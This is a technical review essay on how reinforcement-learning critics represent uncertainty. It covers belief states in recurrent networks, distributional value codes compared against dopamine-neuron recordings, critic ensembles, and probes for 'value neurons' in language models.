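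The trained and untrained networks did differ in their dynamics. In the best random networks, the effect of an odour lasted around 200 steps, compared with about 15 in the belief model, and the effect of a reward lasted as long as that of an odour on average. Of the measures Hennig and colleagues used, only the difference between how long the odour and reward effects lasted reliably separated trained from untrained networks.

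Recurrent units with random, untrained weights can also be enough for much harder tasks. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent units of two standard architectures and trained the layers around them. Across 18 settings of a memory benchmark, one architecture scored 0.464 on average with frozen units and 0.458 with trained ones. The other, a GRU, reached about 89% of its trained score. The benchmark measures task performance, not beliefs, but the results show that a network can succeed at a task with hidden states even if training hasn't shaped its memory.

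The necessity argument is consistent with these results. A random network rarely maps two different histories to the same state, so its states differ for nearly all pairs of histories, including those with different future values. A difference between two states is therefore weak evidence of learning. Stronger evidence would be that training has made a network lose distinctions that don't matter for value and keep the ones that do.

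Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found some evidence of this selectivity. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each available action, and measured the mutual information between the networks' states and the correct beliefs. Mutual information is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, including through relationships that a linear readout would miss. They also added variables to the environment that changed at random and had no effect on reward. During training, the information about these variables fell while the information about the relevant ones rose. In a maze task, both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy.

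With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network still had more information about them than about the relevant ones, because they varied so much. A second trained network estimated the mutual information, and its estimate is only a lower bound. Some of the measured increase for relevant variables could therefore have occurred because the information became easier to extract, not because there was more of it.

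### Beliefs are not always uncertain

A probe that decodes beliefs may not be decoding uncertainty, because a belief can be certain. In Task 1, the hidden state is always known, even though the reward's timing is uncertain. The odour shows that a reward is coming and the reward shows that the trial is over, so the exact belief always gives one of the 25 states a probability of 1. The readout score of 0.61 therefore measures how well the network keeps track of events and elapsed time.

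Hennig and colleagues tested a third task, in which small or large rewards came in hidden blocks of five trials, and again found activity that resembled beliefs. But their belief model inferred the block from the last reward alone and treated that reward as practically free of noise, so its beliefs about the block were always nearly certain, even when a new block had just begun. A critic could therefore match this model by remembering the last reward, without representing uncertainty about the block.

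Beliefs are spread over more than one state only in Task 2. As the mouse waits, the probability that no reward is coming, calculated with Bayes' rule, rises from 0.1 to about 0.21 after two seconds and 0.7 just before the last possible reward time.

Task 2 allows a rough comparison between two moments with similar values. If we ignore rewards from later trials, the correct value is about 0.68 one second after the odour and 0.66 after 2.2 seconds, but the chance that no reward is coming is 0.10 at the earlier moment and 0.30 at the later one. If nothing happens in the next step, the value should rise to 0.72 after the earlier moment and fall to 0.53 after the later one. An accurate critic therefore has to distinguish the two moments even though their values are almost equal. A single unit with a linear readout couldn't do this, because the value would determine its activity, but two units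 could, which fits the success of the two-unit networks.

Hennig and colleagues don't report testing whether the spread of the beliefs can be decoded when value is fixed. Their readout score covers all 25 beliefs together, so it could be high even if the network represented the most likely state well and the degree of doubt poorly. Comparing the two moments above wouldn't answer the question either, because a network could distinguish them by elapsed time alone.

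*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a control that could be adapted for critics. It probes language models for beliefs about the hidden process that generated a text, then compares the probes' accuracy with the accuracy expected if the model tracked only its next-token predictions. Across 40 processes, the probes' advantage over this baseline followed the advantage that theory predicts. In one process, the beliefs and the predictions are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can tell them apart. The same control for a critic would compare a belief probe with one that uses only the value estimate, on a task where their accuracy can differ.

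The mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues measured has a similar limitation. In one of their tasks, an agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and has to remember it to know which way to turn at the junction. If the agent's movements are reliable, its belief is always certain. The corridor of length 50 has 102 possible states, so the belief can carry at most log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, all of which is memory of the sign and the agent's position.

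In another version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, so it can't be sure of its position. The best policies had at least 4.5 bits of mutual information, and across training, mutual information again correlated with reward (0.55). This is better evidence that the networks track beliefs under uncertainty. But a network that stored only the most likely position could also score highly, because the measure doesn't separate where the agent probably is from how sure it should be.

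### Networks that learn within an episode

Meta-training comes closer to the slot-machine example. It trains a network with memory on many short episodes, each with a new task from the same family. The network can then learn about each new task through changes in its internal state, while its weights stay fixed.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on 14 families of tasks whose best possible behaviour they could calculate. In one family, the network predicted the next flip of a coin whose bias changed between episodes of 20 flips. If heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0, the predicted probability of heads is also the predicted value of the next flip. These networks learned from the log-probability they gave to each outcome, so they weren't TD critics, but they predicted the same quantity.

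The networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable from an ideal Bayesian learner's. This implies that their states varied with uncertainty even when the predicted value was the same. If all biases of the coin are equally likely at the start, the best prediction for heads is 0.5 after one head and one tail, and also after nine of each. Another head should raise it to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.524 in the second. A network can't make both predictions from the same state.

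Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' states with those of the ideal learner by training a mapping in each direction. A good mapping has to preserve both the states and the predictions that follow from them. The networks' states mapped well onto the ideal learner's, but the reverse mapping was sometimes less accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks retained unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about a coin, but a network may represent them differently. The states of untrained networks also often mapped well onto the ideal ones, probably because random networks keep almost every history distinct.

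A simpler possible explanation for correct predictions in the coin task is that the network counts steps without representing anything specific to uncertainty. Every flip is visible, so the amount of evidence always equals the number of steps since the episode began. A network could therefore make the right predictions by using the step count to adjust them less after each successive flip.

An experimenter could separate the two by training a critic on episodes in which some outcomes are hidden at random. Two episodes can then have the same length and the same value while one contains much more evidence. Showing both copies of the critic a success would reveal whether the value rises further in the episode with less evidence. For a fixed reward rate, the formula from the slot-machine example even turns the increase into an estimate of the variance that the critic is effectively using:

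Var(p) = V × (value after a success − V)

This test doesn't require a probe. If the increases were correct, something in the critic's state would vary with uncertainty in single episodes, even with value held fixed, and would affect later estimates. Finding which activity is responsible would still require interventions.

An uncertainty signal needn't make a network cautious. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that an ideal Bayesian learner maximizes only expected return, so it doesn't avoid risky options or treat unfamiliar situations as special. It may try an unfamiliar option because the information could increase later returns, but that benefit is already part of the option's expected long-run value. The researchers had to change the meta-training to produce agents that were sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

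### When reward fails to teach the hidden state

The necessity argument is about critics that predict value accurately, but training doesn't always produce one. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with small machines that change their hidden state whenever they receive a symbol. An agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and receives a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. The symbols fully determine the hidden state, so the task requires memory and computation but involves no uncertainty about the present state.

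A GRU trained directly on the correct states learned to identify them perfectly, so the architecture was capable of it. Training on reward alone was much less successful. When the machine had to count in cycles of two or three, a standard method called PPO recovered most of the state information that a network recovered with extra training on the true state. For cycles of eleven, it recovered about a third. A weaker algorithm failed even to learn whether the number of ones was odd or even, and five times as much training didn't help. Allchin examined the features the agent used to choose actions, not a separate critic, but the results suggest that a network can also fail to learn a useful belief state simply because reward is a poor training signal.

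Training a network to predict observations as well as rewards can help it encode uncertainty. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary meta-trained agents with agents whose memory learned by predicting upcoming observations and rewards. They used the same two-way mapping as Mikulik and colleagues because they consider decoding only a measure of correlation. The predictive agents' states were closer to ideal beliefs across a wide range of tasks, even where both kinds of agent behaved optimally.

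The difference also affected behaviour when the agents had to seek information. One task had ten ordinary options, one with a reward of 5 and the others with a reward of 1. An eleventh option gave a reward of at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which of the ten was the good one. The best strategy is to choose the eleventh option once and then keep choosing the option it reveals. In tasks that required agents to actively seek information like this, only the predictive agents learned both good representations and good policies.

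*SkyNet* (2026) reports a more modest effect in a card game. Linear probes couldn't recover the total value of the hidden cards from a baseline agent's internal state. Additional training objectives preserved some of this information, although probe performance remained weak.

The choice of training target matters because a network can lose information about uncertainty that it will need later. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of compressing a belief, represented by a set of sampled possibilities, before an agent uses it. Pretraining the compression on a task-specific target produced large gains when the target captured the parts of the belief that mattered for decisions. But this pretraining could harm performance when the compression discarded uncertainty the agent needed to decide what to find out.

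## What changes when a critic is built to output a distribution or an ensemble?

A critic trained only on the mean return may keep or lose information about uncertainty, depending on whether that information improves its predictions. Designers can remove this dependence by making uncertainty part of the output. A distributional critic predicts how widely returns vary, which is outcome uncertainty. In an ensemble, several critics estimate the same mean from different data, and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

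### Unequal learning rates as a code for spread

A distributional critic has many value units for each situation. In the version that Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed for the brain, unit i has its own value and two learning rates, one for positive errors and one for negative errors:

V_i ← V_i + α⁺δ_i when δ_i > 0

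V_i ← V_i + α⁻δ_i when δ_i ≤ 0

Let τ be the positive rate's share of the two, α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). The unit settles where its upward and downward corrections balance. For a reward of 1 with probability p, that happens when

τp(1 − V) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)V

which gives

V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

Statisticians call this value the τ-expectile of the reward. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean. Optimistic units, with τ above 0.5, settle above the mean, and pessimistic units, with τ below 0.5, settle below it.

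| Unit | Reward of 1, p = 0.1 | Reward of 1, p = 0.5 | Reward of 1, p = 0.9 | Sure reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The even gamble and the sure 0.5 form a matched-mean test. The middle unit has the same value for both, but the outer units' values differ by 0.8 for the gamble and are equal for the sure reward. This gap exists on every trial before the outcome arrives, so the units together meet the first two requirements for an explicit representation. For an even chance of a or b, each unit settles at a + τ(b − a), so doubling both amounts doubles the gap, as it does the standard deviation, whereas the variance quadruples.

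No single unit encodes the distribution. A value of 0.5 appears in every column of the table, and its meaning depends on τ. Averaging the units is also misleading. If τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.18 for a reward with p = 0.1, but 0.1 for a certain reward of 0.1. An experimenter who took the average as the critic's value would conclude that the critic overvalues the gamble, although its τ = 0.5 unit has learned the correct mean for both.

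Many artificial critics instead learn quantiles by using only the sign of each error. With α⁺ = 3 and α⁻ = 1, a unit settles where negative errors are three times as common as positive ones, which is the upper quartile of the returns. For a fair coin, the quantile units settle at 0 or 1.

The choice between expectiles and quantiles matters when the reward is delayed, because each unit then learns from samples of the next step's distribution. A critic that draws those samples directly from its own expectiles underestimates the spread of returns. For a fair coin, the expectiles at the last step are spread evenly between 0 and 1, although the actual return is always 0 or 1. One step earlier, the τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 units settle at 0.25 and 0.75, and one step before that at about 0.34 and 0.66. The gap between them therefore grows from 0.33 to 0.5 to 0.8 as the reward approaches, even though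 the variance of the reward never changes. This ramp appears on every trial in units that do encode uncertainty, but the approximation causes it. Quantile units avoid it because samples of their values reproduce the distribution of returns. An expectile critic can avoid it by first finding a distribution that fits its expectiles and then sampling from that. The simulations by Dabney and colleagues avoided the problem because they used immediate rewards.

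### The same asymmetry inside and outside the learning rule

Niv and colleagues' ramp also depends on unequal treatment of positive and negative errors, but in their model the inequality affects only the firing. Their factor of 1/6 corresponds to τ = 6/7, or about 0.86. For an even chance of 0 or 1, moving that same factor into the learning rule changes nearly everything an experimenter would measure:

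| | Asymmetry only in the firing | Asymmetry also in the learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the outcome | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Coded error after a reward | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| Coded error after no reward | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Average coded error | +0.21 | 0 |

With asymmetric firing alone, average firing over trials grows with the variance, but no unit stores any information about it. Asymmetric learning does store the spread in the values, but it also removes the ramp, so a purely distributional critic of this kind can't explain the 2003 recordings.

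A unit's reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase, can show whether an asymmetry in its responses to positive and negative errors affects learning or only firing. Measuring the asymmetry alone can't show this. If the asymmetry affects only firing, the critic learns the mean and every unit reverses at that mean, however steep its response on either side. If the asymmetry affects learning, each unit reverses at its own learned value, and units that respond relatively strongly to positive errors reverse at larger rewards.

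### Reversal points in dopamine neurons

Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received water in seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. Across 40 dopamine neurons, the reversal points ranged from between the two smallest amounts to between the two largest. The same 5-microlitre drop raised firing significantly in 13 neurons and lowered it significantly in 10. Reversal points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58), so the differences weren't just noise. They also appeared within the mouse with the most recorded neurons.

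In the other task, five different mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, meaning that their response to the 50% odour was closer to their response to the 90% odour than to the 10% odour. Another 9 were significantly pessimistic. Chance would produce about three neurons of either kind in total. Neighbouring GABA neurons, which probably supply the prediction used to compute the error, showed the same mixture. In one mouse, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic.

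The most informative result is the correlation between asymmetry and reversal point (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵). Neurons that responded relatively steeply to positive errors reversed at larger rewards. Dabney and colleagues also simulated neurons whose asymmetry affected only their firing. Noise and saturation could make these neurons' reversal points appear to differ, but couldn't produce the positive correlation.

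The correlation is unlikely to be an artefact of fitting straight lines to a curved response, which can create a false correlation if firing levels off for large errors. Only 6 of 79 tests favoured a curve over a line, and the correlation remained when the team fitted a curved function (r = 0.41, p = 0.006).

The concern about the choice of time window is harder to dismiss. Eshel and colleagues had concluded from the same recordings that the neurons share one response curve and differ mainly in its scale. Over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward, a shared curve explains 80% of the variance. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds, when every reward size produces a burst, and the figure fell to 40%. They acknowledge that this window exaggerates the diversity among the neurons, but they can't measure reversal points without it.

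On average, the neurons' positive slope made up 0.48 of the two slopes combined. This is only weak evidence against the strong asymmetry in Niv and colleagues' 2005 model, because the analysis measured each reward by the average dopamine response to it. On that scale, the average neuron's response is close to a straight line by construction. The differences between neurons are more trustworthy, because the main results also held with other measures of reward.

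Dabney and colleagues then decoded whole reward distributions from the neurons by treating the reversal points and asymmetries as expectiles. In the task with seven amounts, the decoded distribution had several of the same peaks as the real one, and the match got worse when they distorted the asymmetries. The decoding for the three odours is weaker evidence. The team couldn't measure the asymmetries in that task, so they estimated each neuron's asymmetry, τ, from its response to the 50% odour. For an even chance of reward, an expectile equals τ, so this method comes close to assuming the answer for that odour.

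The model also requires each dopamine neuron to send its error mostly to the value neurons that supply its prediction. If the errors mix completely, every value converges on the mean and the distributional code is lost. In simulations, the code persisted even when the wiring was fairly imprecise, but the recordings didn't show which neurons were connected.

### Later recordings

Later work has looked for the learning asymmetry itself. According to the model, an optimistic neuron learns quickly from good surprises, so its response to the next good outcome should shrink sharply. A pessimistic neuron should do the same with bad surprises. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports asymmetries in both scaling and learning in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys. Measuring learning tests the model more directly than measuring reversal points, since a difference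 in firing alone wouldn't affect how quickly a neuron's prediction changes.

In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded from the striatum of mice while odours signalled rewards whose mean and variance changed independently. Activity there reflected the variance as well as the mean. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors mainly encoded the upper end of the reward distribution, and those with D2 receptors mainly encoded the lower end. Removing the dopamine inputs disrupted the code for variance but not the code for the mean. This is the strongest evidence so far that dopamine helps maintain a code for outcome uncertainty. However, the mice didn't have to choose between rewards, so the task couldn't show whether they use this code to make decisions.

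Other findings complicate the idea that the differences between dopamine neurons form one code. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded and labelled individual neurons and found that separate populations carry different amounts of information about reward and behaviour, so some of the diversity may reflect different jobs. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that the dopamine recordings don't explain where the asymmetry comes from, and derives it from neurons that rescale rewards in different ways. A conference poster, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), attributes the distributional critic to neurons with wide projections, which fits poorly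 with the idea of private channels.

A model can also learn the spread of rewards from a single shared error. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) builds on a model in which D1 and D2 neurons together learn a reward's mean and its mean deviation. In a simplified version, positive errors strengthen a D1 weight, negative errors strengthen a D2 weight, and both weights slowly decay. Their sum settles in proportion to E|δ|, the average size of the error. The same quantity produces the averaged ramp in Niv and colleagues' model, but here the weights store it, so it is available within each trial.

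### What predicting a distribution does to the rest of the network

In an artificial network, a distributional target also changes what the shared layers learn. Dabney and colleagues showed networks pictures of dogs and birds. Dogs brought a reward of −1 or +3 with equal probability, and birds always brought +1, so both had a mean of 1. The distributional network learned features that separated dogs from birds, but a network trained by ordinary TD learning didn't. When dogs began to bring +3 every time, the distributional network adjusted its predictions much faster. Most of that advantage disappeared when they replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships as the rewards changed, which suggests that the advantage came from the learned features.

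This clearly shows that the training target can create an internal distinction that value alone doesn't require. An agent can also benefit from learning such a distinction without using it to choose actions. The agents that Dabney and colleagues trained to play Atari games had 200 value predictors, but chose actions by the mean alone and ignored the spread. Their better scores came from learning to predict the distribution.

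### What disagreement between critics measures

The estimates of an ensemble's members get closer together as data accumulate, while the expectile units for a fair coin stay spread out however much data there is. Suppose a designer has ten outcomes, five of them rewarded, and trains many copies of a critic, each on ten outcomes drawn from those ten with repeats allowed. The copies' estimates will have a standard deviation of about 0.16. With a thousand outcomes, half of them rewarded, the standard deviation falls to about 0.016.

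Disagreement still depends on the outcomes as well as on the amount of data. After ten identical rewards of 0.5, every copy predicts 0.5, so the disagreement is zero. An ensemble can therefore pass a matched-mean test without representing outcome uncertainty. One can check for this by adding data and seeing whether the difference in disagreement shrinks. Resampling also fails badly when data are scarce. If the first two outcomes are both rewards, every resample contains only rewards, so all the copies agree on a value of 1 despite having almost no data.

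Training separate copies of a language model takes a lot of compute, so *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave one critic several heads, small output layers that share the rest of the network. The actor learned to solve mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Each head learned from a different sample of the actor's attempts, and the standard deviation across heads served as an exploration bonus. Dai and colleagues prove that, under a linear model of the task, this standard deviation estimates an established bonus based on visit counts. In the simplest case, where every situation has its own feature, the count-based bonus after n visits is 1/√(n + λ), where λ is a small constant, so it falls from about 1 after the first visit to about 0.1 after a hundred.

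This system is designed to pass the uncertainty signal to the actor. The training program adds the bonus to the advantage, an estimate of how much better a response is than expected, and caps the bonus at a set fraction of the advantage's size, so the heads' disagreement has no effect when the estimated advantage is zero. The full method, which also rewards responses to which the actor assigns low probability, gained about three points on a set of competition problems. That gain shows the bonuses are useful, but not that the heads' disagreement matches the critic's real errors. The proof doesn't establish that match either, because it takes the features as given, while a language model has to learn them.

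### Errors that every member shares

Shared layers limit how the heads' estimates can differ. If those layers represent two different partial solutions identically, each head must give both the same value, so all the heads can miss the same difference in value.

A shared training target can erase disagreement even between separate networks. Suppose two critics value the next situation at 0.2 and 0.8. If each learns from its own estimate, they will also disagree about the present situation, but if both learn from the average, they will agree on 0.5. Many methods train both critics on the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, in which case both converge on 0.2. With either shared target, the critics' estimates of the present situation no longer reflect their disagreement about the next one.

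Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, point out a more general limit. Write each critic's estimate as the true value q plus a common error c and a private error e:

Q₁ = q + c + e₁

Q₂ = q + c + e₂

The difference between the two critics is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't include c, the error they share. Adding more critics doesn't help if they also share c. Zou and colleagues therefore combine the disagreement d with a fixed minimum ε, using √(d²/4 + ε²) as the uncertainty scale, so that perfect agreement never counts as certainty. They set ε to 0.05 in a controlled test with artificial noise, and the limits held even when part of the noise was common to both critics. But a constant can't show where the shared error is large, and in a real task someone has to choose ε using situations where the errors are already known.

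An ordinary critic estimates value for one policy, meaning one way of choosing actions, but the policy changes when the actor does. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, argue that ensembles of such critics don't naturally represent uncertainty across policies jointly. For example, two policies might both depend on whether a bridge is safe, so learning about one should change the estimate for the other. Their critics take the policy as an input, so each member of the ensemble is one consistent guess about the value of every policy.

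### Predicting the error itself

Instead of comparing several critics, a designer can train a network to predict how wrong another network will be. Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *CACTO-BIC*, did this for robot control. Their extra network outputs a standard deviation s for each state and learns by minimizing

ln s + error²/(2s²)

For a fixed error, the loss is smallest when s equals the error's absolute size, so s comes to estimate the typical size of the critic's mistakes. The robots' simulated dynamics are deterministic, so these mistakes don't come from outcome uncertainty. They are largest where the true value jumps, for example where a small change of starting position sends the robot round the other side of an obstacle, because the critic is a smooth function and can't follow the jump exactly. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove that error, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty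 in the usual sense either. Starting more practice runs in states with a large s still let the method match the earlier version's performance with 30–40% as many runs.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, try to separate error that learning can remove from error that it can't. Their critic predicts neither reward nor value. It works alongside a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next, and estimates how large the world model's error will remain after training. The agent's reward for exploring is

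current error − predicted final error

Suppose the world model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, coded as 0 or 1, and also for a light that always turns on, coded as 1. Its error is 0.5 in both cases. The coin's error will stay at 0.5, so the exploration reward is zero. The light's error can fall to zero, so the reward is 0.5. An agent that sought out raw error would keep returning to the coin.

The critic has to predict the world model's final error before anyone can observe it, so it trains on the error left after each update of the world model. Bhaskara and Wang expect this to work because predicting how hard something is should be easier than predicting the thing itself, and their tests in a small grid world support this expectation. They also acknowledge that a limited network can't learn everything that is learnable. The critic's estimate of the final error therefore includes whatever this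 world model will never learn, so a signal labelled as irreducible noise may reflect the network's limits as much as randomness in the environment.

### Kind, calibration and use

An ensemble of distributional critics gives separate outputs for the two kinds of uncertainty. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains several quantile critics to help control a simulated electricity network. The spread within the critics' predicted distributions measures outcome uncertainty, and the distance between the distributions measures epistemic uncertainty. Comparing whole distributions reveals disagreements that comparing means would not show. If one critic predicts a sure 0.5 and another predicts an even chance of 0 or 1, their means are equal, but at least one critic must be wrong about the risk. Both measures still depend on the ensemble,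 so if all the critics underestimate the noise in the same way, the error appears in neither.

Checking the calibration of a distribution takes different data from checking an ensemble. For a quantile critic, 10% of the returns in new episodes should fall below the value of its τ = 0.1 unit. Averaging across situations can hide errors in this check. If half of the cues always bring a reward and half never do, a critic that predicts an even chance for every cue will look well calibrated overall but be wrong about each one, so the experimenter has to check groups of situations separately. An ensemble's disagreement is harder to check because it should match the error in the estimated mean, and one return isn't enough to determine the true mean. In a simulator, an experimenter can estimate the true mean by restarting many episodes from the same state and averaging their returns. Even if disagreement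 matches the error on familiar states, it may not rise on unfamiliar ones.

Whether the actor uses the critic's output depends on how the designer connects them. In Zhang's system, a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty during operation switches control from the actor to a slower, more conservative optimization program. This switch is a rule outside the network, so the actor itself doesn't have to respond to uncertainty. In Dai and colleagues' method, disagreement among the critic's estimates shapes the actor during training, and the finished actor can answer questions without the critic.

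## What do the value signals found in language models represent?

Trained language models run without a critic, but several groups have found activity inside them that predicts whether an answer will be right. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make the boldest claim in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, reporting "value neurons" that encode a model's expected reward and "dopamine neurons" that encode its prediction errors.

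Each of these neurons is a single coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Xu and colleagues describe the biological names as an analogy.

### A critic fitted to a finished model

To look for value, Xu and colleagues fit a small critic to the hidden states and leave the language model unchanged. This critic is a probe with 1,024 rectifying units. It reads one layer's hidden state and outputs one number. The model answers each question once and earns a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probe learns from the TD error at each token:

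δ(t) = γV(t+1) − V(t) during the answer

δ(T) = r − V(T) at the last token

Discounting has little effect here because γ is 0.99999. It lowers the starting value by 1% for a 1,000-token answer and by about 15% for a 16,000-token answer, the longest allowed. Discounting would therefore not explain a steep climb in the probe's output.

The training loss could produce a ramp even when nothing is uncertain. Xu and colleagues write the loss as the sum of the squared errors. Ordinary TD learning moves only the earlier estimate towards the later one. If training moves both, it pushes values to change in small steps, because two errors of 0.25 add less to the loss than one error of 0.5. Suppose the first token settles whether the answer will be right, with even chances, and the reward comes three tokens later. The correct value jumps from 0.5 to 1 or 0 at the first token. But the sum of squares is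 smallest if the value on a successful answer goes from 0.5 to 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875 before the reward. Every successful answer would then contain a straight ramp, although nothing was uncertain after the first token. The formula doesn't show whether training moved both estimates, so interpreting ramps in a probe trained with this loss requires checking the code.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

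Xu and colleagues test the probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They score it by AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher value than one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Even a probe that gave the model's exact chance of success on each question would usually score below 1, because sampled answers vary. If those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would score 5/6, or about 0.83.

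They then rank the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe and prune the lowest-ranked ones, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The coordinates that remain are the value neurons. Removing 99% of the coordinates leaves the AUC about the same, or sometimes slightly higher.

A comparison across four models used MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions. These are the average AUCs:

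| Predictor | MATH500 | ARC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first answer token | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did, by 0.77 to 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 to 0.63 on ARC. A hidden state almost certainly contains information about length and topic, and the value neurons in this comparison come from layers 2 to 4, where the model has done little processing of the problem. Some of the neurons' predictive power could come from detecting the kinds of question that tend to be hard. That would still be useful information about value, but it would be a more modest finding than evidence of an internal expectation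 of reward.

The lead over question length is also small for the amount of data. A fifth of MATH500 is 100 problems, so a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. The value neurons' scores also come from the best pruning ratio in each case, which favors them. Some evidence suggests that the signal isn't specific to one dataset. A probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, compared with 0.66 for question length. At the end of the answer, when the hidden state can reflect all of the model's working, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems.

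The linear probe in the table is a version of one that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) describe in *No Answer Needed*. They trained linear probes on a model's activity after it had read a trivia question and before it began to answer. In three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. This transfer makes it less likely that the probes had only learned the quirks of one dataset. The linear probe's lower score in Xu and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence about sparse value neurons, because their own probe differs from it in shape and training target as well as in the number of coordinates.

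A probe for correctness might also succeed without finding an estimate of the model's chance of being right. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to identify the right option and another to identify the option the model would choose. The choice probe was often more than 90% accurate, and the right-answer probe was correct more often than the model. Some of that advantage may come from what the probe learned from the labelled answers. But if a hidden state contains both a likely right answer and a different answer that the model plans to give, a correctness probe can use the mismatch to predict failure, even if the model never compares the two.

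### What pruning and zeroing can show

Pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but the rest may also contain the information, since a new probe trained only on the other 99% might do just as well.

The choice of coordinates is fairly stable. Xu and colleagues measure overlap as the number of shared coordinates divided by the number in either set. For the top 1% of coordinates, the overlap between GSM8K and ARC was above 0.6 in one layer of a model with 14 billion parameters. The overlap between a base model and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning was 0.28 and 0.29, when chance would give 0.005. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have created all of these coordinates, and many of them were probably useful for predicting text.

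The most striking result comes from setting the value neurons to zero in a model with 7 billion parameters. Unmodified, it solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in one layer at a time:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
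| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

These coordinates clearly matter to the model, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because they represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of success might give up too early or fail to check its work, but it should still be able to do easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage, which zeroing the coordinates can cause by putting the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

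Language models have a few coordinates with unusually large activations, and removing one can damage performance regardless of what it encodes. Xu and colleagues therefore zeroed four other kinds of influential component in layer 2 as controls. The most damaging control reduced accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. On ARC, the losses were 2.4 and 16.0 points. This is evidence that the value neurons aren't just the influential components that were already known. But the controls were in layer 2, which had the smallest loss of the four layers in the first experiment, so they don't explain the near-total collapse in layer 5.

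Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and name large activations and the probe's stability across rollouts (sampled answers) as possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers to the same questions might pick different coordinates. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

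### Prediction errors with noisy labels

The dopamine neurons are supposed to carry the TD error. To train a probe for it, Xu and colleagues label each paragraph of an answer with how much it changed the estimated chance of success. They estimate this chance, the value of an unfinished answer, by sampling K completions and taking the share that are correct. The probe's input is the activity averaged over the paragraph, after rescaling each coordinate by its mean and spread within that answer.

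Each estimate has a standard error of

√(V(1 − V)/K)

which is largest when the chance of success is 0.5. The labels are therefore noisiest where the outcome is most uncertain. This would be harmless if every label counted, but Xu and colleagues keep only errors larger than 0.3 in size. Noise can push a label over that threshold even when the paragraph changed nothing.

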